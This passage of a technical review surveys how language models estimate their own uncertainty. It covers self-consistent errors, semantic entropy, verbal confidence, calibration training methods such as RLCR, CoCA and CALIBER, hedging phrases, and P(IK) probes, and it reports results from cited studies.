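Grouping answers cannot help if every sample contains the same mistake. Cheang and colleagues give the example of a model that gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. Obama and Chicago appear together so often in training data that the model strongly associates them, and it draws on this association in much the same way as when it recalls a true fact.

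Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common self-consistent errors are. They call an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and all 15 sampled answers match it in meaning. Among the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, which ranged from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, which sampling can find, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

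They then tested how well different signals separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table shows each signal's AUROC, averaged over four models and two datasets, TriviaQA and SciQ (science questions).

| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Predictor on hidden states, trained on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |
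| Predictor on hidden states, trained on the same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Semantic entropy scores 0.46 partly because Tan and colleagues selected these errors for their agreement. The drops in the other rows are more informative because those signals do not measure agreement. A predictor trained on agreement scores would have the same problem as semantic entropy. Using a second model helps more. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Adding a predictor trained on another model's hidden states raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75 to 0.83, even when the training questions came from the other dataset.

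Models sometimes make confident errors even when they know the answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) examined errors on questions whose answers the models knew, and between 10% and 40% of these errors exceeded the threshold for high certainty. *HACK* (2025) reports a range of 9% to 43% across several models, prompts and measures of certainty.

Post-training can make repetition more common. Under Liu's stricter grouping rule, all ten answers fell into one group on 1.0% of questions for the base Qwen3 14B and 28.5% for the post-trained version. But the effect varies widely, and the share was only 5.5% for a post-trained Llama 3.2 3B and 0.5% for Tulu 3, whose developers used a different training recipe. In one chain of models built on Mistral 7B, the share rose from 0% to 1.5% after finetuning on example responses, then to 4.0% after DPO. This fits the earlier finding that DPO damages semantic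 calibration.

On questions where all ten answers agree, sampling gives every question the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. Liu found that the entropy of the token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.603 on these questions, which is only a little better than chance.

### Errors that rewording does not correct

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, sort wrong answers by whether the model can produce the right one under other conditions. They varied the wording of each question with up to 30 paraphrases, and also varied the instructions and the sampling settings, without adding any hints. A question that the model originally got wrong then falls into one of three classes:

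- a semantic illusion, if at least one variation produces the right answer;
- expressed uncertainty, if none does but at least one produces an admission such as "I don't know";
- a confabulation, if every variation produces a confident wrong answer.

The term "confabulation" can be confusing here because Farquhar and colleagues use it for wrong answers that change with the random seed. In their example, a model sometimes names the right target of the drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one, which Kim and colleagues would class as a semantic illusion. "Persistent error" is a clearer name for the class in which nothing recovers the right answer. Persistent errors can vary between samples, as when a model names ten different wrong cities, and sampling can detect these. It can't detect persistent errors in which the model repeats the same wrong answer.

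Kim and colleagues applied this scheme to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting false answers. The methods received only the original question. The table gives each class's share of the wrong responses and the average share of that class that seven uncertainty-based detectors missed. Kim and colleagues sorted the responses once using only instructions that require an answer, and once with an added instruction that allows "I don't know".

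| Class | Share, answer demanded | Share, "I don't know" allowed | Missed, answer demanded | Missed, "I don't know" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent error | 36% | 4% | 34.2% | 50.4% |
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% | 35.6% | 35.9% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% | 22.9% | 30.8% |

Allowing the model to answer "I don't know" cut persistent errors from 36% to 4%, with most reclassified as expressed uncertainty. This is encouraging, but a question was reclassified if the model admitted uncertainty under just one variation, even if it answered confidently under all the others. The drop therefore shows that the model will usually express uncertainty under at least one variation, not that it would normally abstain.

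On average, the detectors missed about half of the remaining persistent errors, but the rate differed widely between detectors, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points. It makes sense that uncertainty-based methods struggle with these errors, since no variation produced any doubt. Because so few persistent errors remained, the ones the detectors missed made up only about 2% of all wrong responses, compared with about 23% for missed semantic illusions.

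Which signal works best depends on the class:

- Verbal signals, which come from what the model states, were best at detecting expressed uncertainty and worst at detecting persistent errors.
- Latent signals, which come from internal states, detected persistent errors best, and detected them better than they did semantic illusions.
- Semantic signals, which come from agreement between samples, were best at correcting semantic illusions, where the right answer is among those the model can produce.

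Each group contains only two to four methods, and some methods belong to two groups, so these comparisons are suggestive at most. The groups differ more clearly in how many errors they corrected. Uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 2% to 4% of the persistent errors. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of persistent errors.

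The scheme may count some lucky guesses as "accessible" knowledge. On questions classed as semantic illusions, the median share of paraphrases that produced the right answer was only 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama. Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases did not give the answer away, but a model that gets many attempts at a question with few plausible answers will sometimes guess right.

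The classification does expose a problem with ordinary benchmarks. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers on hallucination, and only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. If a benchmark treats all wrong answers the same, a detector can score well by flagging those in which the model already admitted doubt.

### Sampling against other signals

Sampling works best when answers are easy to compare. On the long scientific answers in Müller and colleagues' benchmark, where only the final answers had to match, agreement between samples was the only one of four signals that was well calibrated. Liu's results, which may seem to conflict with this, come from much shorter answers to questions chosen to elicit misconceptions. Separate chains of reasoning also have more opportunity to diverge than short answers do if the model is unsure.

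The advantage does not extend to every task. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 estimators on four tasks, using Mistral 7B and two Llama 2 models. On short factual questions drawn from Wikipedia, the strongest groups of estimators used token probabilities, either alone or combined with samples. Estimators that compare only the text of the samples were useful on these questions and on long factual answers. They did less well at detecting claims that a supplied document does not support and cases where a model failed to reject a question about an invented entity.

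The ranking of the estimators also changed from task to task. Agnimo and colleagues measured this with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. For a fixed model, $\tau$ between tasks averaged only 0.09 to 0.13. On the document task with Llama 2 13B, answer length predicted errors better than any of the 46 estimators. The models are old and small, but the instability is a reason not to choose a signal for a new domain just because it did best in another.

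### Does agreement fall as questions become less familiar?

None of these studies measures how agreement changes with familiarity while holding difficulty constant. Müller and colleagues found that answers varied more on GPQA and SciBench, a set of university-level science problems, but those questions are also harder.

The closest study is by Cheang and colleagues, who asked models for the parents, spouses and birth dates of people in Wikidata. They used Wikipedia page views as a proxy for how often each person appears in training data. For each error, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the answer. If this changed the model's output distribution more than it did for the average correct answer, they called the error "associated", because it depended on what the model had learned about the person. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B.

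| Popularity of the person | Correct | Associated error | Unassociated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third of the scale | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest third of the scale | 52% | 14% | 34% |

In a separate test, they sampled five answers per question and measured agreement. Agreement distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.84, but the AUROC for associated errors was only 0.62. The figures for Mistral 7B were nearly the same. Associated errors made up about 1% of all errors in the least popular group of people and 29% in the most popular. Together, these results imply that agreement falls as people become more obscure, and that repeated errors are more typical of famous people.

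This inference may not hold for other questions or models. Questions about names and dates have many possible answers, but a model could make the same guess every time on a question with one obvious default. Cheang and colleagues also measured agreement in base models, and Liu's results suggest that some assistants' answers would vary less.

For the model to stay calibrated, agreement has to fall as far as accuracy does. With five samples, the largest group of matching answers is always at least 20% of the total, and with ten it is at least 10%, even when no two answers agree. Accuracy on questions about the least popular people was only 5%, so samples this small guarantee overconfidence on them.

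## Confidence the model states in words or numbers

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from an assistant is to ask for one. A common prompt, which Kim and Kang used, asks for a best guess and then for the probability, between 0.0 and 1.0, that the guess is correct. Other prompts use a scale from 0 to 100, ask for several guesses with a probability for each, or ask for a hedging phrase such as "fairly certain" instead of a number. All of these work on models that return only text, and they require generating only a few extra tokens, while sampling requires many whole answers.

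A model can state its confidence as a number before or after it answers. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) point out in *CALIBER* that these are different estimates. Before answering, the model can only estimate its chance of getting the question right. Afterwards, it can use the answer and any reasoning behind it to estimate the chance that this particular answer is right. If a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten, it should state 0.6 before every attempt. After each attempt, it should ideally state a number near 1 if the answer is correct and near 0 if it is wrong.

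### Why the number need not match the answers

When a model states a confidence of 0.9, it predicts that number as text from the prompt and what it has written so far. This process doesn't count how often the model would repeat the same answer. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) cites earlier reports that, as a result, a model may give one answer with 100% confidence and then, when sampled again, a different answer with 95%.

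To test what affects a model's stated confidence, Kim and Kang replaced the guesses of five open models with answers they had chosen themselves and had the models write only the probability. On TriviaQA, the standard form of a correct answer got 0.114 more confidence than another accepted form of the same answer. Across the datasets, the reference answer got only 0.056 more than a plausible wrong one, and the two got the same number in 46% of pairs. On questions a model had answered wrongly, it was about as confident in its own wrong answer as in the right one. The models were less confident in absurd answers taken from unrelated questions, which averaged 0.183.

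For the models' own answers, stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.433 and an average AUROC of 0.702 across 20 combinations of model and dataset. It was useful for ranking the answers, but it was far from the actual accuracy.

### Suggestibility

*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) proposes that models are suggestible, meaning that when a model has learned little about a claim, the claim's presence in the prompt raises the model's confidence in it. A model that has never learned when the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born might give 60% confidence to 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to 1990.

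They treat this as a multiplier. Suppose that the stated confidence $f(c)$ in a claim $c$ is the model's underlying confidence times a factor $\beta$, and that $\beta$ is about the same for all rival answers to one question. If the set $C$ contains every possible answer and only one can be true, the underlying confidences add up to 1, so

$$\beta\approx\sum_{c\in C}f(c).$$

Dividing each stated confidence by $\beta$, the total across the competing answers, removes the inflation. If the model states a confidence of 0.6 in 1980, 0.6 in 1990 and 0.3 in 1985, the total is 1.5 and the corrected confidence in 1980 is 0.6/1.5 = 0.4. In practice, the model generates the competing answers itself, a second model gives less weight to those that overlap, and totals below 1 count as 1.

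To test the hypothesis, Wang and Stengel-Eskin computed these totals for Qwen3 8B on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. If the model could detect when it lacked knowledge, its totals should be near 1 on the questions it got right and near 0 on those it got wrong. Many wrong answers did get a confidence near 0, but other totals were so high that the mean and median totals were both higher for the questions the model got wrong. This evidence is indirect, because the test used P(True) instead of a stated number and treated wrong answers as a sign of missing knowledge.

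The correction was also tested on stated probabilities, using SimpleQA. The baseline prompt asked for several guesses and their probabilities in one reply. The correction instead asked about each guess separately and divided its probability by the total. This brought the probabilities down to a more realistic level, lowering ECE from 0.338 to 0.213 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.535 to 0.208 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It didn't make them much better at picking out errors, as AUROC went from 0.632 to 0.607 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.566 to 0.595 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

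### Answering before considering alternatives

Podolak and Verma give a different explanation, that the model states a number before it has explored other possible answers. They tested a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 270 questions and controlled how long it reasoned, cutting it off at a fixed number of tokens or appending "Wait," to make it continue. For comparison, they computed semantic entropy from ten answers generated without reasoning, which took about 220 tokens per question. The table gives the AUROC of each signal.

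| Questions | Stated, no reasoning | Stated, about 200 tokens of reasoning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Factual | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Mathematical | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

The factual questions are the most informative because accuracy on them barely changed with reasoning (0.51 to 0.53), so the better ranking did not come from better answers. Confidence was still too high, averaging around 80% on wrong answers over the whole set even with longer reasoning. The comparison with semantic entropy is also less direct than it appears, because the two signals were computed for different answers.

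Podolak and Verma conclude that DeepSeek has no hidden confidence that it can simply read out. Their main evidence is a test in which GPT-4o-mini saw only DeepSeek's reasoning and estimated which answer DeepSeek would give. The spread of that estimate detected DeepSeek's errors almost as well as DeepSeek's own stated confidence did (AUROC 0.841 versus 0.851).

This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The prompt told DeepSeek to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned, and its reasoning included remarks such as "I'm pretty confident about that". A reader could pick up these remarks whatever the confidence was based on. The two scores also had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so they often differed on which answers were doubtful. Tan and colleagues' predictors, trained on the hidden states of other models, could detect errors without any reasoning, so those models, at least, contain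 information about their errors that their stated confidence may not reflect.

The two explanations are compatible. A model that evaluates one claim in isolation has no alternatives to compare it with, and both remedies supply them. Both explanations also suggest that overconfidence will be worst on unfamiliar questions, where the model has too little information to reject the claim.

### Training models to state their confidence

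Training can link a model's stated confidence to its accuracy. In an early example, *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to state a confidence that matched its measured accuracy on question-answer pairs, according to *Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). More recent work incorporates stated confidence into reinforcement learning.

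Ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable problems rewards only correct answers, which leaves the stated number without any reason to be accurate. When Finlay and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model this way on mathematics, its ECE on GPQA rose from 0.248 to 0.400, and its AUROC fell from 0.626 to 0.503. Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), which Damani and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, adds a penalty based on the Brier score. With $s$ for the stated confidence and $o$ for the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), the reward is

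$$R=o-(s-o)^2.$$

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward works out as

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p^2-(s-p)^2.$$

The best choice of $s$ is therefore $p$, the true probability. The reward is then $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model gets the highest reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the penalty alone, a model could give a useless answer, state a confidence of 0 and get a perfect score. Li and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a model first for accuracy and then only for confidence. Its replies became very short, and when given a solvable vector problem, it stated a confidence of 0.003 and asked for more context.

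#### CoCA: confidence before the answer

CoCA, a method from Li and colleagues, trains the model to state its confidence before it answers. The model attempts each training question several times, and the target for its stated confidence is the share of attempts that are correct. The confidence reward applies only to the tokens that state the confidence, and the accuracy reward applies only to the answer tokens.

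Three sizes of Qwen2.5 received confidence training on mathematics alone, then were tested on mathematics, programming and factual questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA. Programming and factual questions are out of domain for the confidence training, though not for Qwen2.5's pretraining.

| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Mathematics | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
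| 1.5B | Programming | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| 1.5B | Facts | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| 3B | Mathematics | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| 3B | Programming | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| 3B | Facts | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 7B | Mathematics | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| 7B | Programming | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| 7B | Facts | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

ECE fell and AUROC rose in every row, so training on mathematics improved stated confidence outside mathematics too, though unevenly. The 3B model's ECE on programming barely changed, and the 7B model's ECE on facts was still more than twice its ECE on mathematics. Better accuracy explains part of the improvement in mathematics, especially for the 1.5B model, whose accuracy rose from 14% to 37%. It explains little of the improvement on facts, where the 1.5B model's accuracy rose by only four points.

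CoCA states its confidence before answering, which takes about 10 tokens, whereas RLCR states it after the answer, which took about 840 tokens in mathematics. In this comparison of 7B models, RLCR's confidence was better at separating correct from incorrect answers in mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.85 against CoCA's 0.73. CoCA was slightly ahead on programming and factual questions. One plausible reason for the difference between subjects is that working through a mathematical problem shows whether the method succeeded, while writing down a name gives little indication of whether it is the right one.

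#### CALIBER: confidence before and after

CALIBER trains a model to state both numbers. The first should match the share of attempts at the question that succeed, and the second should match whether this attempt is correct. Finlay and colleagues used CALIBER to train models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics problems, and also trained the same models with RLCR. The table gives results for the confidence stated after the answer. The accuracy figures are for the CALIBER models, and "untrained" means before any training on confidence.

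| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ECE, untrained | ECE, RLCR | ECE, CALIBER | Brier, CALIBER | AUROC, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (in domain) | 7B | 0.780 | 0.208 | 0.092 | 0.028 | 0.130 | 0.806 |
| GPQA | 7B | 0.382 | 0.419 | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0.246 | 0.585 |
| TriviaQA | 7B | 0.630 | 0.276 | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.173 | 0.809 |
| SimpleQA | 7B | 0.050 | 0.720 | 0.546 | 0.296 | 0.163 | 0.669 |
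| Mathematics (in domain) | 30B | 0.817 | 0.137 | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.115 | 0.797 |
| GPQA | 30B | 0.580 | 0.248 | 0.130 | 0.025 | 0.205 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 30B | 0.570 | 0.298 | 0.144 | 0.111 | 0.170 | 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 30B | 0.049 | 0.887 | 0.437 | 0.399 | 0.214 | 0.673 |

CALIBER lowered ECE on every dataset, but ECE was still higher out of domain than in domain, though only barely for the 30B model on GPQA. The in-domain ECE is somewhat understated because Finlay and colleagues used the same mathematics test set to choose which stage of training to keep. On TriviaQA, confidence still ranked correct answers above incorrect ones well. For the 7B model on GPQA, AUROC was 0.584 before training and 0.585 after, so training improved only the overall level of confidence.

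Finlay and colleagues interpret SimpleQA separately because every method got only about 5% of the questions right, which makes estimates of calibration and ranking less reliable. They also regard it as a more extreme shift than the other two. It is the best test here of unfamiliar questions because the models lack most of the knowledge needed to answer its questions, and the results are poor. An ECE of 0.296 at 5% accuracy is consistent with a mean confidence of about 0.35. A model that stated 0.05 every time would have a Brier score of about 0.05, far better than CALIBER's 0.163 and 0.214, although nobody could choose that number without knowing the accuracy in advance.

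Good calibration in-domain doesn't guarantee good calibration elsewhere. Finlay and colleagues also trained models with the two targets swapped. In mathematics, the swapped 7B model was as well calibrated as the CALIBER model, with an ECE of 0.024 against 0.028, but its ECE rose to 0.128 on TriviaQA and 0.529 on SimpleQA. A 30B model trained with a simplified version of CoCA had an ECE of 0.023 in mathematics, but its AUROC of 0.508 suggests that it stated nearly the same confidence every time. Constant confidence stays calibrated only while accuracy stays the same, and on SimpleQA the model's ECE was 0.756. The simplified version left out CoCA's separate rewards for confidence and answers, so this result isn't evidence against the original method.

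Corrections fitted in domain sometimes worsened classifiers' calibration under shift. In contrast, CoCA and CALIBER lowered ECE in every out-of-domain test in the two tables above, although both were trained only on mathematics. A gap between domains usually remained, and CALIBER's calibration errors were largest on SimpleQA, where the models were least accurate.

### Does "probably" keep its meaning?

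Assistants often express confidence with a hedging phrase instead of a number. The phrase does not have to mean what a human would mean by it. If a model's answers containing "probably" were right 70% of the time in every field, users could learn to read the word as a 70% chance of being right.

In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) tested whether hedging phrases indicate a stable level of accuracy. They asked seven assistants to include one hedging phrase in each answer, on seven datasets that included medicine, law and mathematics, and measured the accuracy of the answers containing each phrase. In their example, GPT-4o was "fairly certain" 31 times on one dataset and right 20 of those times, an accuracy of 0.65. They then used each phrase's accuracy as the confidence for new answers containing that phrase.

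For confidence stated in phrases, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.082 on new questions from the same dataset. On questions from other datasets it was 0.177, slightly worse than the 0.166 for numbers the models stated directly. The in-domain comparison favours phrases because each phrase's value was set from graded answers, while the numbers were left unadjusted.

The accuracy of some GPT-4o phrases, including "probably", varied greatly between datasets. Phrases tended to be more accurate on datasets where the model was more accurate overall, with an average correlation of 0.76. A phrase that is right 80% of the time in an easy field may therefore be right only half the time in a hard one. The ranking of phrases by accuracy also changed between datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order everywhere. Larger and more accurate models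 were generally more consistent.

These results don't show whether the model uses the word differently or is less accurate at the same level of confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) addresses this by comparing hedging phrases with how often the model's sampled answers agree, instead of with accuracy. For 13 models and 11 datasets, Liu and Cohan measured the average agreement associated with each phrase and used it to predict agreement on new questions. The average error was about 0.12 when the new questions came from the same dataset and 0.20 when they came from a different one. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. The same phrase therefore corresponds to different levels of agreement on different datasets, as well as different levels of accuracy.

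The order of phrases was much more stable in this study when Liu and Cohan counted the absence of any hedge as a phrase, with a rank correlation of at least 0.68 for most models. Without it, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it did not fall for Qwen3 1.7B. In an unfamiliar field, whether the model hedged at all is therefore more informative than whether it said "probably" or "presumably".

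People also interpret the same expression of confidence differently. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, represent each phrase as a distribution over the probabilities readers might take it to mean. Their system estimates how confident an answer sounds, corrects that estimate using graded answers, and has a language model rewrite the answer with a phrase that fits. It improved calibration by up to 58% in domain. Like any correction fitted to graded answers, this one could fail in a new field.

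### Is stated confidence better than token probability?

Published comparisons disagree on whether a model's stated confidence is more reliable than its probabilities. Kim and Kang cite two of them. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian and colleagues, 2023) found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni and colleagues, 2024) found token probabilities better than stated confidence on less common questions. Kim and Kang's own experiment shows that the result can depend on how researchers measure token probability.

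Whether stated confidence looked better than the token score depended on the prompt used to compute the token score. On the same answers, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702, compared with 0.568 for the token score after the bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Switching between these prompts clearly changed which signal was better in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, both by AUROC and by ECE.

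Telling the model to give only a short guess, with no mention of confidence, was enough to put the token score slightly ahead on AUROC, so asking for confidence was not the main factor. The grading rule also mattered: when the prompt was just the question, accepting only exact matches, which lowers accuracy, shifted the ECE comparison by 0.181 in favour of the token score. These experiments used short English answers without reasoning, mostly from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, although the effect of the prompt also appeared in models of up to 72 billion.

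When a model judges its own answers, Kim and Kang recommend computing the token score under the prompt that produced the answer. ECE comparisons on unfamiliar questions still need care because they depend on accuracy. The higher token scores from the original prompt were better calibrated than the lower scores from the bare question in 8 of 10 cases with accuracy above 0.5, but in none with accuracy below 0.5. A score that is low on every question will therefore seem well calibrated on unfamiliar ones, even if it does not respond to unfamiliarity. To detect this, a study has to report AUROC and compare mean confidence on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

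## Predictors trained to tell whether the model knows

Researchers can also estimate confidence by grading the model's answers to a set of questions and training a predictor on the grades. Some add an extra output, called a head, to the language model and finetune the two together. Others leave the model unchanged and train a probe, a small classifier whose input is the model's hidden states (the vectors that each layer passes to the next). The predictor can also be a model that uses only text, such as a finetuned copy of the original or a different language model. An early system for BERT used a random forest.

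The simplest probe needs only two averages. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, take the hidden state $h$ at the last token of each question. They average it over the questions the model gets right, giving $\mu_+$, and over those it gets wrong, giving $\mu_-$. With $w=\mu_+-\mu_-$ and $\mu$ for the midpoint of the two averages, the score of a new question is

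$$s(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

A positive score means the question lies nearer along $w$ to the ones the model gets right. Like semantic entropy, the score can rank questions but isn't a probability. As few as 160 graded questions were enough to find a useful direction.

As with stated confidence, the estimate can come before or after the answer. Only a predictor that uses the answer as well as the question can give different scores to different answers to the same question. Xia and colleagues compared a question-only probe with SAPLMA, a probe on the hidden state at the end of the answer. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying popularity, SAPLMA ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.88 against 0.82, but the question-only probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.08 against 0.14. The same was true on SciQ.

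A question can be unfamiliar to the model but still in domain for these predictors. A trivia dataset contains many questions the model can't answer correctly, so a predictor trained on it has many examples of missing knowledge.

### P(IK) away from trivia

Kadavath and colleagues trained a head on TriviaQA to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know", and tested it on other tasks. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were correct, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". The cross-entropy loss on these labels is lowest when the head outputs 20/30, so the head learns to estimate the share of sampled answers that are correct.

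The table gives results for the model with 52 billion parameters. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the missing last word of a passage. The second predictor was trained on every task in the table except GSM8K, so GSM8K is out of domain for both predictors. A question counts as known if more than half of the sampled answers are correct.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on TriviaQA | Brier, trained on four tasks |
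|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Predictors trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic questions well, but not LAMBADA passages or GSM8K problems. Training on more tasks improved AUROC on GSM8K by 0.128, but the added tasks included arithmetic, which may account for much of the gain. Larger models generally transferred better.

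P(IK) was very well calibrated on TriviaQA but often poorly calibrated elsewhere, usually erring towards underconfidence. On LAMBADA the trivia-trained head gave uniformly low scores, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 0.5. On GSM8K the trivia-trained head was mostly underconfident, while the head trained on four tasks was better calibrated overall but overconfident.

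This underconfidence can be seen as a case of the usual classifier pattern, in which confidence stays too high as accuracy falls. P(IK) is itself a classifier with two classes, "know" and "don't know", so too little confidence in the answer is also too much confidence in "don't know". Suppose P(IK) is 0.1 for each of ten passages and the model completes seven of them correctly. The success rate is 0.7, so confidence in the answers is 0.6 too low, and the implied 0.9 confidence in failure is 0.6 too high.

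Whether the predictor is too cautious or overconfident may then depend on which class the new questions resemble. LAMBADA passages don't look much like trivia that the model knows. After training on arithmetic that the model can do, the head may predict that the model can solve a word problem too. Kadavath and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, a trained predictor has no fixed tendency towards caution or overconfidence in a new field.

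### Self-knowledge or difficulty?

P(IK) could do well just by learning which questions are hard for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different pretraining data. They then looked at the TriviaQA questions that only one model answered correctly, 650 for model A and 826 for model B.

| | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
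|---|---|---|
| Average P(IK) of A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Average P(IK) of B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each head gave higher scores to the questions its own model got right, so P(IK) contains some information about the particular model. If both heads measured the same general difficulty, both would score the same group of questions higher. The differences are only 5.5 and 6.8 points, though, and both heads gave an average of about 0.41 to questions their own model got wrong.

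Even these differences don't require introspection, because each head could have learned from the training labels which topics its model is weak on. A second experiment tested this by training each model to predict the other's record. Model B predicted B's record better than model A did (AUROC 0.872 against 0.846), but both predicted A's record equally well (0.863).

P(IK) responds to other information in the prompt as well as the wording of the question. For an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt began with a relevant Wikipedia article, although the training prompts contained no such articles. Correct hints for GSM8K problems raised P(IK) more than misleading hints did, and hints taken from other problems lowered it.

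Later work initially found even less evidence of self-knowledge. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) finetuned Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict, from the question alone, which MMLU questions Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's 78.2%.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, suggest that such comparisons hide a small effect. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, with about 80% agreement on factual questions and 75% in mathematics, so a probe on one model's hidden states can predict another model's success reasonably well. They trained probes on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and compared them on the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. Probes on a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, statistically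 significant for all nine combinations of model and dataset, but no advantage in mathematics. All the probes did much worse on these questions than on the full test sets.

A predictor trained on an ordinary benchmark therefore seems to learn mostly which questions are hard for models in general. This is enough to rank questions when the models have similar strengths. It would be less useful in a field that one model's training covered and another's did not, where self-knowledge would matter most.

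Relying on difficulty that models share helps a predictor transfer between them. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B as a predictor on the records of eight models, including both questions and answers. On Qwen3 32B, which was not among the eight, the predictor had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.029, compared with 0.073 for that model's own token-based confidence. The predictor transferred less completely to another dataset. It ranked answers better than a predictor trained on that dataset, but matched the other predictor's calibration only after a correction fitted to 5% of the dataset.

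### Probes on new datasets

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found the best transfer for a question-only probe. For each of six models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they derived a direction from TriviaQA and tested it on five other question sets. For comparison, they trained a text-only predictor on a separate model's embeddings of the questions, and asked each of the six models to state its confidence. The table shows AUROC averaged over the six models.

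| Test questions | Probe | Text-only predictor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (in domain) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The text-only predictor was slightly better in domain and much worse on most of the other sets, so it had probably learned patterns specific to trivia questions. The probe kept most of its ability to rank answers, except on medals and GSM8K. These results don't settle whether the model has self-knowledge, because the comparison did not include probes on another language model's hidden states.

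In one of the models, the highest-scoring correct answers about people concerned Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Replies of "I don't know" scored lowest. The direction may partly reflect whether the model recognizes a name, since models have internal features dedicated to that. This would help explain why the direction failed on GSM8K, where correct answers depend on reasoning, but not why it worked on simple arithmetic. Directions learned from narrow datasets, such as one about medals, were mostly unrelated to one another. The direction learned from TriviaQA transferred best, probably because that dataset's questions are varied.

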